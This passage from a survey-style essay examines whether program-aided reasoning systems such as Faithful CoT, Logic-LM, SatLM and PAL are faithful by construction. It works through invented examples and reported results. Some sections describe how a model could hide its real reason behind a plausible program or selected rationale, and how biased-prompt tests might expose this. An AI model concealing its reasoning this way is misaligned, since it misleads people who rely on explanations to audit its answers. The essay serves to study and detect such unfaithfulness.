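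Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, accepted that the predictor received only those words, but denied that this was enough to explain the label. They imagined a reviewer who calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and that its training also rewards it for picking words that people would give as reasons. It might then infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. A reader would attribute the label to "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed it.

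In such a case the system predicts, selects and predicts again, rather than selecting and then predicting, and the hidden first prediction is the one that matters. A model that settles on 8 and then writes `answer = 8` works in the same order. Jacovi and Goldberg called some explanations of this general sort "faithful, but functionally useless".

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the selected words could carry information that a reader would miss. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible labels, where chance is 50%, the classifier was right 59.7% and 62.8% of the time for two older systems, and 52.2% for FRESH, the system whose paper introduced the phrase "by construction" in its title. On news stories with four topics, where chance is 25%, it was right 41.4% and 42.4% of the time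 for the older systems and 35.4% for FRESH. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions, but they did not take these results as proof that the predictors did so.

A Python interpreter is a better second stage than a trained predictor. It isn't trained with the model, so the two can't develop a private encoding, and a person who knows Python can work out what each line contributes. But the interpreter can't remove a decision that the model has already made in the first stage.

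The difference between the two programs matters when someone wants to challenge an answer, which is one of the uses of explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg consider. A user who thinks that the price was $4, or that Olivia bought only four bagels, can change that value in the bagel program and see how the answer changes. The program `answer = 8` contains neither value, so the user can only dispute the 8 itself.

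### The system's answer and the model's reasoning

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two things the program might explain, the output of the whole system (the model and the solver) and the model's reasoning. In their introduction, Lyu and colleagues promise a faithful explanation of "how the final answer is produced", but their conclusion refers to "how the model arrives at the answer". Strictly speaking, the solver arrives at the answer in their system, and the model only writes the program.

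Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a footnote to the guarantee, they write that they don't claim to make the translation stage (their name for setup) interpretable. They call that stage "still opaque" in their section on limitations, and they conclude that their pipeline as a whole is not entirely interpretable. So they claim to have explained the bracket in the formula, but say they have not explained P(C | Q). Despite the name Faithful CoT, they don't claim that the program reveals what the model was thinking.

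How much this matters depends on the question. For the bagels, setup means finding three numbers and choosing two operations, which most people can check. A forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend is harder to check. A program might multiply the number of previous arrests by 0.7 and add 2 for the defendant's neighbourhood. Python would calculate the score correctly, and a judge could see that the neighbourhood raised it, which is useful to know. But the judge couldn't see where the 0.7 and the 2 came from, or whether the defendant's race had affected the model's choice of them.

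The guarantee also covers only part of the text, because the solver in Faithful CoT runs the code but not the comments. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did nothing to make the two agree. They later tried three rules on the maths datasets: the smaller questions in the comments must not depend on each other in a circle, the code must use only values that its comment lists, and it must use all of them. They estimated that 1.0% to 8.9% of the existing chains broke at least one rule. Enforcing all three lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the dataset.

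Variable names, like comments, can be wrong without changing a program's output. Suppose someone swapped two names in the bagel program, giving `bagels = 3` and `bagel_cost = 5`. The program would still return 8, because swapping the two values doesn't change their product. It would still determine the answer, but a reader would think Olivia bought three bagels at $5 each. Names are a large part of what makes these programs readable, and nothing in the argument guarantees that they are right.

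### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers on these systems don't all define "faithful" the same way, so their guarantees differ. For Lyu and colleagues, a faithful chain can be wrong. If the program for Olivia's question has a plus sign instead of a minus sign and returns 38, it accurately shows how the system got 38. This is useful because a reader can find the mistake.

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) made a similar system for logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into formulas, a solver derives a result from them, and either fixed rules or a language model turns the result into an answer. They say the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In one of their examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the wrong constraint for two people, Dan and Eve. The solver's deductions from that constraint were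 sound. Lyu and colleagues would call the result faithful but wrong, whereas Logic-LM's guarantee doesn't cover it because the formulation was incorrect.

The condition is hard to check and hard to meet. A solver can reject a formulation that breaks the rules of its language, but not one that misstates the puzzle. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. When a formulation didn't run, the system fell back on an ordinary chain of thought, so about two-thirds of its answers on that test came without a solver. When Pan and colleagues let GPT-4 revise its formulations in response to the solver's error messages, the share that ran rose to 39.8%, but accuracy among those fell slightly, to 58.8%. These results are from 2023, and current models may well do better, but their formulations can also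 run and still be wrong.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, use "faithful" in a third way, to describe a system whose computations mirror the standard definition of logical validity. Their system has no solver. One language model selects statements from a given text, and another sees only those statements and writes what follows from them. The system then adds the new statement to the text and repeats the cycle.

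Creswell and Shanahan call a sequence of such steps connected if every selected statement comes from the original text or an earlier step. A connected sequence is valid if each new statement follows logically from the statements selected for it. The model that draws the inferences isn't given the question, so it can't guess the answer and work backwards. Their guarantee of validity assumes that the inferences are correct, which they acknowledge they can't guarantee.

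Creswell and Shanahan's system is less reliable than Faithful CoT at deriving the answer, which Faithful CoT leaves to Python, but it is stricter about where facts come from. Its selecting model picks statements by number, so it can't invent any. In Faithful CoT's program about whether a pear sinks, the model supplied both densities from memory. Lyu and colleagues count that program as faithful, but by Creswell and Shanahan's definition it isn't even connected, because the question doesn't mention a density.

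Applied to Olivia's question, the three definitions agree on only one program:

| Program | Faithful CoT | Logic-LM | Creswell and Shanahan's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 5 × 3, returns 8 | Faithful | Faithful | Valid |
| 23 + 5 × 3, returns 38 | Faithful | No guarantee, because the formulation is wrong | Not valid, because 38 doesn't follow from the question |
| `answer = 8` | Faithful | Unclear, because the line doesn't formulate the problem | Not valid, because the 8 doesn't follow from any selected statement |

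More recent papers haven't settled the question. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calls a model's reasoning faithful only if the procedure is correct and changing the reasoning would change the answer accordingly. The program with the plus sign meets only the second requirement. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the reasoning's causal tie to the answer from whether an observer can efficiently check each step. The program `answer = 8` has the causal tie but no steps to check.

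### When forty programs vote

The argument so far assumes that one program produces each answer. When the three groups used voting, their systems ran 40 programs for each question and reported the most common result. Voting raised Faithful CoT's accuracy with Codex from 47.2% to 61.4% on AQuA. But with voting, step 1 no longer holds as written, because the reported answer depends on the results of all 40 programs.

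Here is an invented tally for Olivia's question:

| What the program computes | Number of programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 − 5 × 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 23, minus 3 five times in a loop | 4 | 8 |
| 5 + 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Nothing; it reads `answer = 8` | 2 | 8 |
| 23 − 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 23 + 5 × 3 | 4 | 38 |

The system reports 8, which received 21 votes, while 20 received 15 and 38 received 4. The model wrote 23 − 3 more often than any other calculation, but its result, 20, lost the vote. The programs that return 8 differ from one another. Two of them add the number of bagels to the price, which gives 8 by coincidence, and two contain no calculation.

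Lyu and colleagues describe this procedure as choosing a final chain by a vote on the answers, so a user would see one of the 21 programs that returned 8. If it is one of the 13 that compute 23 − 5 × 3, it returned the reported answer but didn't determine it. 8 would still win by 20 votes to 15 if that program were deleted, and by 20 to 16 if it were rewritten to return 20. The user can correct the displayed program or introduce an error into it without changing the reported answer, which is what Lyu and colleagues object to in an ordinary chain of thought. Removing all 13 of those programs would change the answer, because 8 would then have 8 votes and lose to 20, which has 15.

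Searching for a good chain need not cause this problem. Creswell and Shanahan's system also explores many candidate chains, but it picks the one with the best score and takes its answer from that chain, without a vote among the candidates. The chosen chain therefore still leads to the answer by itself.

The argument can still work for voting if we treat the 40 programs and the counting rule as one large program. Deterministic software runs all of it, so steps 1 to 3 hold again. The faithful explanation is then the 40 programs and the fact that 21 of them returned 8, which is accurate but more than most users would read.

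Voting also makes the answer depend on the part of the system that Lyu and colleagues call opaque. As the number of programs grows, the share that return 8 gets closer to P(8 | Q), the total probability that the model writes a program returning 8. The answer 8 wins because the model is more likely to write programs that return 8 than programs that return any other number. A user with a single program can follow its calculation without asking why the model wrote it. When there is a vote, the answer also depends on how often the model writes each program, and running the programs doesn't explain that.

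## When the inference is done before the program runs

The bagel program leaves a multiplication and a subtraction to Python, while `answer = 8` leaves no calculation at all. Both programs determine the answer, so the argument for faithfulness by construction applies to both. How much each one explains depends on how much of the inference the model had done before it finished writing the program, and systems that run programs differ widely in this.

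*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides answering a question into three parts. Parsing turns the wording into a formal description of the problem, planning finds the steps that lead from this description to the answer, and execution carries them out. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. In PAL, Program of Thoughts and Faithful CoT, the model usually parses and plans, and the solver only executes. Many questions also need facts or judgements that their wording doesn't supply, and the model has to provide those before execution.

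### Leaving the plan to the solver

Ye and colleagues wanted to remove the need for the model to plan as well. In their system, SatLM, the model writes constraints, which are statements that must all be true, and a solver called Z3 looks for values that satisfy them. In one small example, the constraints are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the goal is to find x − 2. Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0. To get this from a few lines of arithmetic in Python, a model would first have to work out that adding the equations gives 2x = 4, a step the model never writes in SatLM.

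If Φ stands for the constraints, V for the unknowns in them, Q for the quantity that the question asks about and a for a possible answer, Z3 looks for an a that makes this formula true:

∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

The quantity equals *a* whenever all the constraints hold. Ye and colleagues call the result "correct by construction", provided the model has parsed the question correctly.

The comparison of the three ways of dividing the work used the same version of Codex as the earlier papers. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt.

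| Dataset | Chain of thought | Program | Constraints and Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM-Sys (the part of GSM8K with systems of equations) | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter (five-step deductions) | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |

Constraints brought no benefit on GSM8K as a whole, probably because the wording of most school problems already suggests the order of the steps. On the problems with systems of equations, they beat programs by 26 points. Ye and colleagues give two reasons. Constraints stay closer to the wording of the question, so the model makes fewer mistakes in writing them, and Z3 avoids the model's planning mistakes, such as manipulating an equation wrongly. The second reason implies that in the program-based systems, the model did much of the inference, and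 often got it wrong, before Python ran the program.

The family relations are a useful case because Faithful CoT also has a special solver for them. Ye and colleagues point out that this solver does no planning. In the story about Gabrielle, the model picks the route from Vincent through Dorothy to Gabrielle before the solver runs, and the solver only combines the two relations along it.

Faithful CoT's robot planner does more, because it finds the actions itself, but the model still has to interpret the user's request. Lyu and colleagues report a failure on the request "Clear the jalapeno chips off the counter". The model's goal correctly required that the chips not be on the counter, but it also required that they not be on the table, in the trash, in the bowl or with the user. The user had asked only for the first condition, and the planner could not detect that the model had added the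 others.

Z3 can catch some bad setups that Python can't. It reports when constraints contradict each other, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do, and when they allow more than one answer. But it can't catch a misreading of the problem if the resulting constraints are consistent. It would accept `money_left = 8` like any other constraint on Olivia's money.

The solver also cannot add a premise that the model left out. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A reader would conclude that Harry gains knowledge. A solver given only a literal translation returns "uncertain", because the translation omits the facts that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book.

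This problem persists with models newer than those of 2023. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of logic problems, gets its reference answers by running formal translations of the problems. Two models translated each problem independently, and the results went through several rounds of auditing and a review by human experts. *HyperLogic* still warns that the models may have misinterpreted a problem in the same way, and that correct execution doesn't guarantee an answer that reflects the original text.

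Handing the planning to a solver also means that a reader of the two equations sees the premises and the answer, 0, but no steps between them. Ye and colleagues note that every solver they considered can produce a proof on request. A proof shows that the answer follows from the constraints, but it need not match the order in which the solver searched. One common kind, which they mention, derives a contradiction from the assumption that the answer is wrong, and few users would recognise that as the reason Harry learned something from a book.

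### Leaving the solver almost nothing to do

Towards the other end of the scale, the model has already judged the material the program receives. PAL's vegetable program is a mild case. The question mixes vegetables with furniture and three fridges, but the program lists only the vegetables, so Python adds 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 to get 7. If the list wrongly included the fridges, Python would add them too and return 10.

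The sorting is the only part of this question that requires knowledge of the world, and Codex did it well. On questions of this kind, Gao and colleagues measured Codex's accuracy at 37.6% when it answered directly, 73.0% with a chain of thought and 96.7% with PAL. To score that high with PAL, Codex must have listed the right objects and numbers nearly every time, so its main weakness was addition. A short calculation by the solver can therefore improve accuracy a great deal even when it is only a small part of what a person would call the reasoning.

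*MuSR* (2023), a test of reasoning about stories, requires a much harder judgement in one part, where the model has to assign people to two tasks. For PAL, the researchers instructed the model to write a program that gives each person a number for skill at a task, gives each pair a number for how well they work together, and adds up the numbers for each option.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams have total skill scores of 5 and 6, and the model gives them 3 and 1 for teamwork. The first team wins by 8 to 7. If the model had given both teams 2 for teamwork, the second would have won by 8 to 7. The program adds correctly either way. Anything someone might want explained, such as why the two people on the first team work well together, was settled when the model chose the teamwork scores, before the program ran.

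Python has even less to do in Faithful CoT's sports example, where the question is whether the sentence "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is plausible. The program stores "football" as the player's sport and "hockey" as the phrase's sport, then checks whether the two words are the same. They aren't, so the sentence is implausible. In the pear example, the model has supplied both densities and the rule for comparing them, so the Datalog interpreter only has to check whether 0.6 is greater than 1.

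That program largely restates reasoning that the model has just finished in its comments. The comments give the densities of a pear and of water before the first line of code, and most readers could work out the answer from those. Similarly, a model that writes a long chain of thought before any program can solve a maths problem in that text and copy the resulting number into the code.

Accuracy results are only weak evidence that the inference was done before the program ran. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) found that answers from model-written code were not always better than answers from reasoning in text, even on tasks that code could solve. That would happen if some of the code left the difficult part to the model, but also if code meant to solve the problem contained a mistake.

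A hard-coded answer is the extreme case, and it can be less obvious than a program containing only `answer = 8`. If the last line of the full bagel program, `answer = money_left`, were replaced with `answer = 8`, Python would still multiply 5 by 3 and subtract 15 from 23, but nothing would use the result. Someone skimming the program would think it calculates Olivia's change. A partly hard-coded version might contain `money_spent = 15`, which leaves only the subtraction to Python.

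Arranged by how much the solver has to do, the cases look like this:

| Case | What the model settles during setup | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Two equations in SatLM | The equations and the quantity to find | Finds the steps and carries them out |
| A snack that isn't sweet | The state the kitchen should end up in | Finds a sequence of actions |
| Olivia's bagels | Three numbers and two operations | Multiplies once and subtracts once |
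| Counting vegetables | Which objects count, and how many there are of each | Adds five numbers |
| Choosing a team | Every score for skill and teamwork | Adds the scores for each option |
| The footballer and the puck | Both sports | Checks whether two words match |
| The pear | Both densities and the rule | Checks whether 0.6 is greater than 1 |
| `answer = 8` | The answer | Stores it |

The guarantee of faithfulness is the same in every row. The order is rough because it mixes the amount of work with the kind of work, and a long program can combine several rows. For example, one line may add up quantities given in the question, and the next may multiply the total by a factor that the model made up.

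### The errors on StrategyQA

If the model does most of the inference during setup, most of the errors should occur there. StrategyQA is the best dataset for checking this because Lyu and colleagues sorted 70 of Faithful CoT's errors on it by cause. Invalid Datalog and endless subquestions, described earlier, made up 53% of those errors. The remaining errors are better evidence of where the reasoning happens.

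In 17% of the 70 cases, the model generated an irrelevant sub-question. For example, to determine whether toast for a vegan would have margarine instead of butter, it generated a question about the difference between a vegan and a vegetarian. In 10%, it got a fact wrong. When asked whether the largest city in New Mexico is also known as Yootó, it correctly identified the city as Albuquerque but then output that Albuquerque is also known as Yootó, which is a name for Santa Fe.

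Another 10% had correct facts but a bad rule for combining them. Asked whether solo pianists require a conductor, the model accurately defined a solo pianist, a conductor and an orchestra, but then wrote a rule that the answer is yes only if a solo pianist is not a conductor. That rule contains the only real inference in the chain, and the model wrote it before the Datalog interpreter started.

Smaller groups of errors arose in the conversion to code. In 6% of cases the model began its rule with "The answer is No only if" where the format required "Yes", which reversed the result. In 3% the code contradicted the comment above it. For example, the model wrote that *The Lucy Show* and *JAG* are different television series, then wrote a line of Datalog that made them the same one.

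Lyu and colleagues traced 69 of the 70 errors to something the model wrote. They could not explain the remaining one, in which the interpreter returned false when they expected true. The sample overstates how often setup goes wrong, since it contains only questions that an ordinary chain of thought had answered correctly. Even so, the solver's reliability was almost irrelevant to whether these answers were right.

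Errors on family relations support the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 of them. In 41, the model had a relation backwards, such as "mother" for "daughter", and in 30 it had some other wrong relation. In another 12, it picked a route between relatives that didn't lead to the answer. Most of the rest were mistakes in the dataset.

### Classifiers that decide before they select

The text classifiers that researchers called faithful by construction in 2020 had the same weakness, which is easy to see in FRESH, the system described in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. First, a model reads the whole text and learns to predict its label. The system then measures how much each word mattered to that model and keeps the highest-scoring words or passage. Finally, a separate classifier learns to predict the label from the selected words alone.

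FRESH thus selects the evidence using a model that has already learned to predict the label from the whole text, then makes a second prediction from that evidence. The FRESH paper says that the importance scores needn't be faithful to the first model, and acknowledges that the approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected".

FRESH worked well as a classifier. On film reviews, it had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 using 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model that read all of it. On single sentences from reviews, it scored 0.81 using 20% of the words, compared with 0.90 for the model that read them all.

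The researchers also asked people to classify film reviews from short passages. People were right 92% of the time with FRESH's passages, 99% with passages that a person had chosen as evidence, and 84% with random passages of the same length. Sufficiency therefore proves little, since even a random passage is often enough to tell whether a reviewer liked a film.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished two ways such a selection can mislead. In a "Trojan explanation", the selected text encodes the decision in a form a reader wouldn't notice, such as the position of the words or the number of commas. In a "dominant selector", the selector bases the decision on one reason but passes on a different one that looks respectable, as in their example of the review of the film about Iran.

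They looked for Trojans in punctuation as well as in positions. A classifier received only the counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features, and guessed the system's decision. It was right 41.4% of the time with counts from whole news stories. With counts from the selected words, it was right 46.8% and 47.7% of the time for two older systems and 43.3% for FRESH. Selecting the words had made the punctuation slightly more informative about the decision, but this doesn't establish that any system relied on punctuation.

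Programs are much better protected against hidden signals than against a dominant selector. The number of commas in a comment or the length of a name doesn't affect how Python runs the code, and a person can look up what each symbol does. But a dominant selector doesn't need a hidden signal. If a model has already decided which of two teams it prefers, it can write teamwork scores that make that team win, and the program will look exactly like one where the model chose the scores before the winner.

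### Concepts that carry more than their names

In a related design, the concept bottleneck, a number can contain more information than its label suggests. One network estimates from an input whether each of several named concepts is present. A second network uses only those estimates to make the final prediction. A doctor might then read that a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease depended on "increased tremors" rather than on thousands of readings from a motion sensor.

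*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. A second network that received only these concepts should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

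The researchers had trained the first network without reference to odd and even numbers, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer. The extra information came from its output, which gave a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. That probability depended on where the image lay relative to the network's boundary for a 4 or a 5. Different digits lie at different distances from the boundary, and the second network learned to use those differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains the effect in general terms, noting that reducing an image to a few such numbers preserves some of its structure.

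Information also leaked when Mahinpei and colleagues trained the two networks together. In an artificial task, the label depended on whether at least two of three hidden values were positive, and the concepts covered only two of the three. A network given correct yes-or-no labels for those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The concept bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two estimates must have also carried information about the third value. Restricting the estimates to yes or no doesn't fully prevent leakage. Even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than the researchers expected.

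The constants that a model makes up for a program can have a similar problem. The name `teamwork` suggests that a 3 measures how well two people get on, but the model's general impression of the option, or of one of the people, may also have affected the number. Unlike the second network, Python has learned nothing and can't decode an impression, but an extra point still counts towards the total whatever it stands for.

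### Names and comments that the solver ignores

The cases so far show that a program can omit what led the model to write it. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 provide direct evidence that setup depends on text that doesn't affect execution.

In the first, Gao and colleagues removed the comments from PAL's worked examples, then also replaced the variable names with random characters. Random names don't change what a program does when Python runs it. They tested Codex on questions about the colours of objects in a row, dates, and a table of penguins. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

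| Worked examples | Coloured objects | Dates | Penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PAL examples | 95.2 | 76.2 | 93.3 |
| Without comments | 91.1 | 69.1 | 91.3 |
| Without comments, with random names | 79.9 | 63.4 | 91.9 |
| Chain of thought, for comparison | 84.4 | 64.8 | 79.2 |

Without meaningful names, PAL did worse than a chain of thought on two of the three tasks. Since Python runs code equally well with any names, the loss must come from the model writing worse programs. On the third task, about penguins, PAL's score rose slightly, so names don't always matter.

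Lyu and colleagues changed the variable names in Faithful CoT's examples and saw a smaller effect. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% on GSM8K and from 58.9% to 56.2% on family relations, and did not change on dates. The examples kept their comments, which probably made up for the new names.

In the second experiment, they removed the comments instead. This made little difference on maths problems and dates, but accuracy on family relations fell from 58.9% to 9.3%. Restoring only the one-line statement that a program will answer the following subquestions raised it to 39.6%. Lyu and colleagues report this gain as 31.3 points in their text, but the scores in their appendix imply 30.3. Restoring the subquestions as well, but not the supporting quotations from the story, raised accuracy to 51.8%.

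The line contains no information about any family, and the solver never uses it. Codex probably needed it as a cue for what sort of text to produce, because Lyu and colleagues had invented the notation for family relations and Codex would not have seen it in training. The exact wording mattered little, since accuracy fell by only three points when they rephrased the line.

Both experiments show that the program a model writes depends partly on text that the solver skips, and the guarantee doesn't cover that dependence. A user who sees only the code, with the comments stripped out, may be missing the part that the model depended on most. But the experiments measured average accuracy after a change to the examples in the prompt, so they can't show how a comment influenced one particular program. They also don't show that Codex was hiding anything.

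### Testing setup with a biased prompt

A more targeted test would adapt the experiments that revealed unfaithful chains of thought, in which researchers put a misleading cue in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. A researcher could ask a model to write programs for the same questions twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is 20", then run both sets and count how often the result changed to the suggested value.

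The programs that changed would be the interesting ones. For Olivia's question, a model could reach 20 by writing `answer = 20`, which is easy to spot. It could also write 23 − 3, as if Olivia had bought a single bagel. This looks like an ordinary misreading, and no one could tell from the code that the remark had caused it. Models also make this mistake without any remark, so the researcher would need to ask the question without the remark to find out how often.

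Judgement questions would probably be more vulnerable than arithmetic. In the team-assignment task, a hint favouring one option could raise a teamwork score from 1 to 3 and leave no other trace. The answer would still depend on the question and the hint only through the program, which is the structural test used to argue for faithfulness. A biased model could therefore pass that test on every question, and someone reading its programs would still misunderstand why it preferred one team.

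### Changing the numbers in the question

A simpler check is to change a number in the question, without adding a misleading hint, and see whether the answer changes as it should. There are two ways to do this, and they detect different faults.

The first check is to keep the program and change the number inside it. If Olivia buys six bagels, the full bagel program returns 5. The version with `answer = 8` in its last line still returns 8, which shows that its answer doesn't depend on its calculation. This check takes little compute and doesn't require running the model again.

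The second way is to give the model the altered question and let it write a new program. This shows whether the model has memorised an answer, because a model that has memorised 8 may write it again. It can't rule out hard-coding, since a model that works out 23 − 18 in advance can write `answer = 5`.

Large numbers make the second check more informative, and GSM-hard, the version of GSM8K with large numbers, works as such a test. Codex got 5.0% of its questions right when it answered directly, 23.1% with a chain of thought, and 61.2% with PAL. PAL could hardly have done so much better if Codex had normally worked out the answer first and written it into the program, so most of the correct programs must have left the arithmetic to Python.

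That is good evidence against widespread hard-coding, at least for Codex on difficult arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about easy arithmetic. A model may well have Python compute 9,318,738 × 75 and still write 15 in the program instead of 5 × 3. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so they can work out more answers in advance, though they may not do so.

PAL scored 72.0% on GSM8K, almost 11 points higher than on GSM-hard. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so the drop suggests that Codex sometimes wrote a different program just because a number was large or the altered question made no sense. Errors in the new reference answers may also account for some of the drop.

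Neither check tests the judgements at the lower end of the scale. Changing the numbers tests whether the program does the arithmetic, but not where its other premises came from. If the question mentions three potatoes instead of two, the vegetable program correctly returns 8, but this doesn't test the decision to count potatoes as vegetables. The question about the pear has no numbers to change. One could ask about a stone instead, but the model would then supply a new density from memory, so a correct answer would only show that it knows about stones.

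### What a visible constant makes possible

A defender of programs can accept all of this and reply that a constant in a program is at least visible. Anyone can read that the pear has a density of 0.6, look the figure up and object if it is wrong. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about their method's errors on GSM8K. Nearly half began with a wrong subquestion in the comments, which a user who can't program could still find and edit or delete.

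A chain of thought would also show the density, but correcting it there may not change the model's answer. If a user changes 0.6 to 1.2 in the Datalog program and runs it again, the answer will change to yes. People who disagree about the answer can therefore debate a particular number instead, and run the program to see exactly what follows from each figure. Correcting a comment doesn't guarantee a different result, because the model must then rewrite the code below it.

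How useful this is depends on whether anyone can judge the number. Users can check a density against its correct value. They can also check the list of vegetables, and PAL's example includes a comment that the chair, tables and fridges don't count. But a teamwork score of 3 has no correct value to check against. A user can change it to 1 and see the other team win, but can't tell from the program which score is right or why the model chose 3.

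Users also can't correct a premise that the program omits. Jacovi and Goldberg's list of ways someone might dispute a decision includes the complaint that the model wrongly ignored part of the text. To make that complaint about a program, a user has to reread the original question and notice what the model left out. If the question mentions that the shop gave Olivia a $2 discount but the program omits it, Python will return the wrong amount even if every constant in the program is correct.

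## Programs that return the right answer for a bad reason

A program that leaves out Olivia's discount returns the wrong amount, so a user who checks the amount may find the fault. A faulty program that returns the right amount is harder to catch. In the invented vote on Olivia's question, two programs got the correct 8 by adding her five bagels to their $3 price. Such a program determines the answer but doesn't justify it, because adding bagels to dollars is no reason to believe she has $8 left.

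Researchers knew about such programs well before PAL. In semantic parsing, a system learns to turn sentences into small programs, often from data that contain only each sentence and its correct result. *From Language to Programs* (2017) calls a program spurious if it gets the correct result without reflecting what the sentence means. In its example, a system could learn to find "the man in the yellow hat" by looking for a red shirt, which works only when the man in the yellow hat is also wearing a red shirt.

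### Testing thirty numbers

In mathematics, a bad reason can look like careful checking. Suppose a question asks whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and a model writes this program:

`answer = all((n**3 - n) % 6 == 0 for n in range(1, 31))`

Python tries every n from 1 to 30, finds no remainder and returns `True`, which is correct. Now suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is always prime, and the program tests the same thirty values. All thirty results are prime, so Python returns `True` again, but the answer is wrong because when n is 40, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Both programs rely on the assumption that whatever holds for thirty numbers holds for all of them.

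A good reason for the first answer is that n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Among three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides the product. The program's tests can also justify the answer, because whether 6 divides n³ − n depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6. Testing any six consecutive numbers therefore settles the question. The program's thirty tests are more than enough, but the program doesn't include this argument.

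This fault is common enough that *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) includes an automatic grader for it, the Toy Case Judge, which flags solutions that generalize from a few numerical examples. Many of the paper's problems concern all positive values of a, b and c, so no list of examples could be a proof.

### The crowd-workers' verdicts on Faithful CoT

Lyu and colleagues checked how often Faithful CoT's correct answers came from correct reasoning. They asked crowd-workers to judge the code and comments in Codex-written programs that had led to correct answers. A worker could accept both the code and the comments, blame the comments, blame the code, call the question flawed or report being confused. At least three people judged each program, and the majority decided.

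Most of the workers had experience with the relevant programming language. The recruitment site had no category for Datalog, so people who knew Scala judged the StrategyQA programs. It had none for the planning language PDDL either, so Lyu and colleagues judged the robot plans themselves.

The judges found 66.7% of the chains fully correct on StrategyQA, 87.9% on dates, 88.0% on family relations, 92.0% on maths problems, 94.0% on robot plans and 100% on sport. The StrategyQA sample was small. StrategyQA, dates and sport shared 100 chains equally, and their percentages fit 33 chains each, so the 66.7% is 22 chains out of 33. The true share for StrategyQA could easily be anywhere from a half to four-fifths.

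Lyu and colleagues also inspected the workers' judgements for the three lowest-scoring datasets and report that workers had marked correct chains as incorrect 8.3% of the time on StrategyQA, 41.7% on dates and 100% on family relations. These must be shares of the rejections, since the workers accepted most chains. On dates, some workers mistakenly thought the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to get the answer. On family relations, ambiguities in the dataset confused them, such as whether a child's grandmother is one's mother or mother-in-law. The family relations result is therefore not evidence of bad programs, and the StrategyQA result hardly changes.

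The system correctly answered yes to a StrategyQA question about whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. But in its intermediate steps, the model wrote a sub-question about which countries are in Pakistan and answered it with Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. Like the density of the pear, this false premise entered during setup, and the Datalog interpreter could not reject it.

Lyu and colleagues attribute such cases partly to chance, because a bad program can easily be right about a yes-or-no question. Their figures are consistent with this. Faithful CoT answered 63.0% of StrategyQA questions correctly. If two-thirds of those answers had a correct chain, about 42% of all questions had both a correct answer and a correct chain, and another 21% had a correct answer from a flawed chain. Tossing a coin for the 58% of questions without both would have given correct answers to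 about 29% of all questions.

Semantic parsing researchers can guard against lucky programs by running them on other inputs. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset that pairs each sentence with four different images, and counted a program as correct only if it was right about all four. This cut the chance of a lucky success from 1/2 to 1/16. This check wouldn't work for the Karachi program, which consists of supposed facts about one place and has no other input to run on.

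In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) compared programs for related inputs and favoured those that treated a shared phrase the same way. A similar check would be to ask Faithful CoT whether Kabul is in Pakistan. A yes would expose the false premise, but a model that writes a new program for each question might not repeat its mistake.

### Programs sorted by their mathematics

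The Faithful CoT study checked whether a chain was correct, while Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined what kind of mathematics the program used. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, they gave five models the harder maths problems from ASDiv and sorted the resulting programs into six classes.

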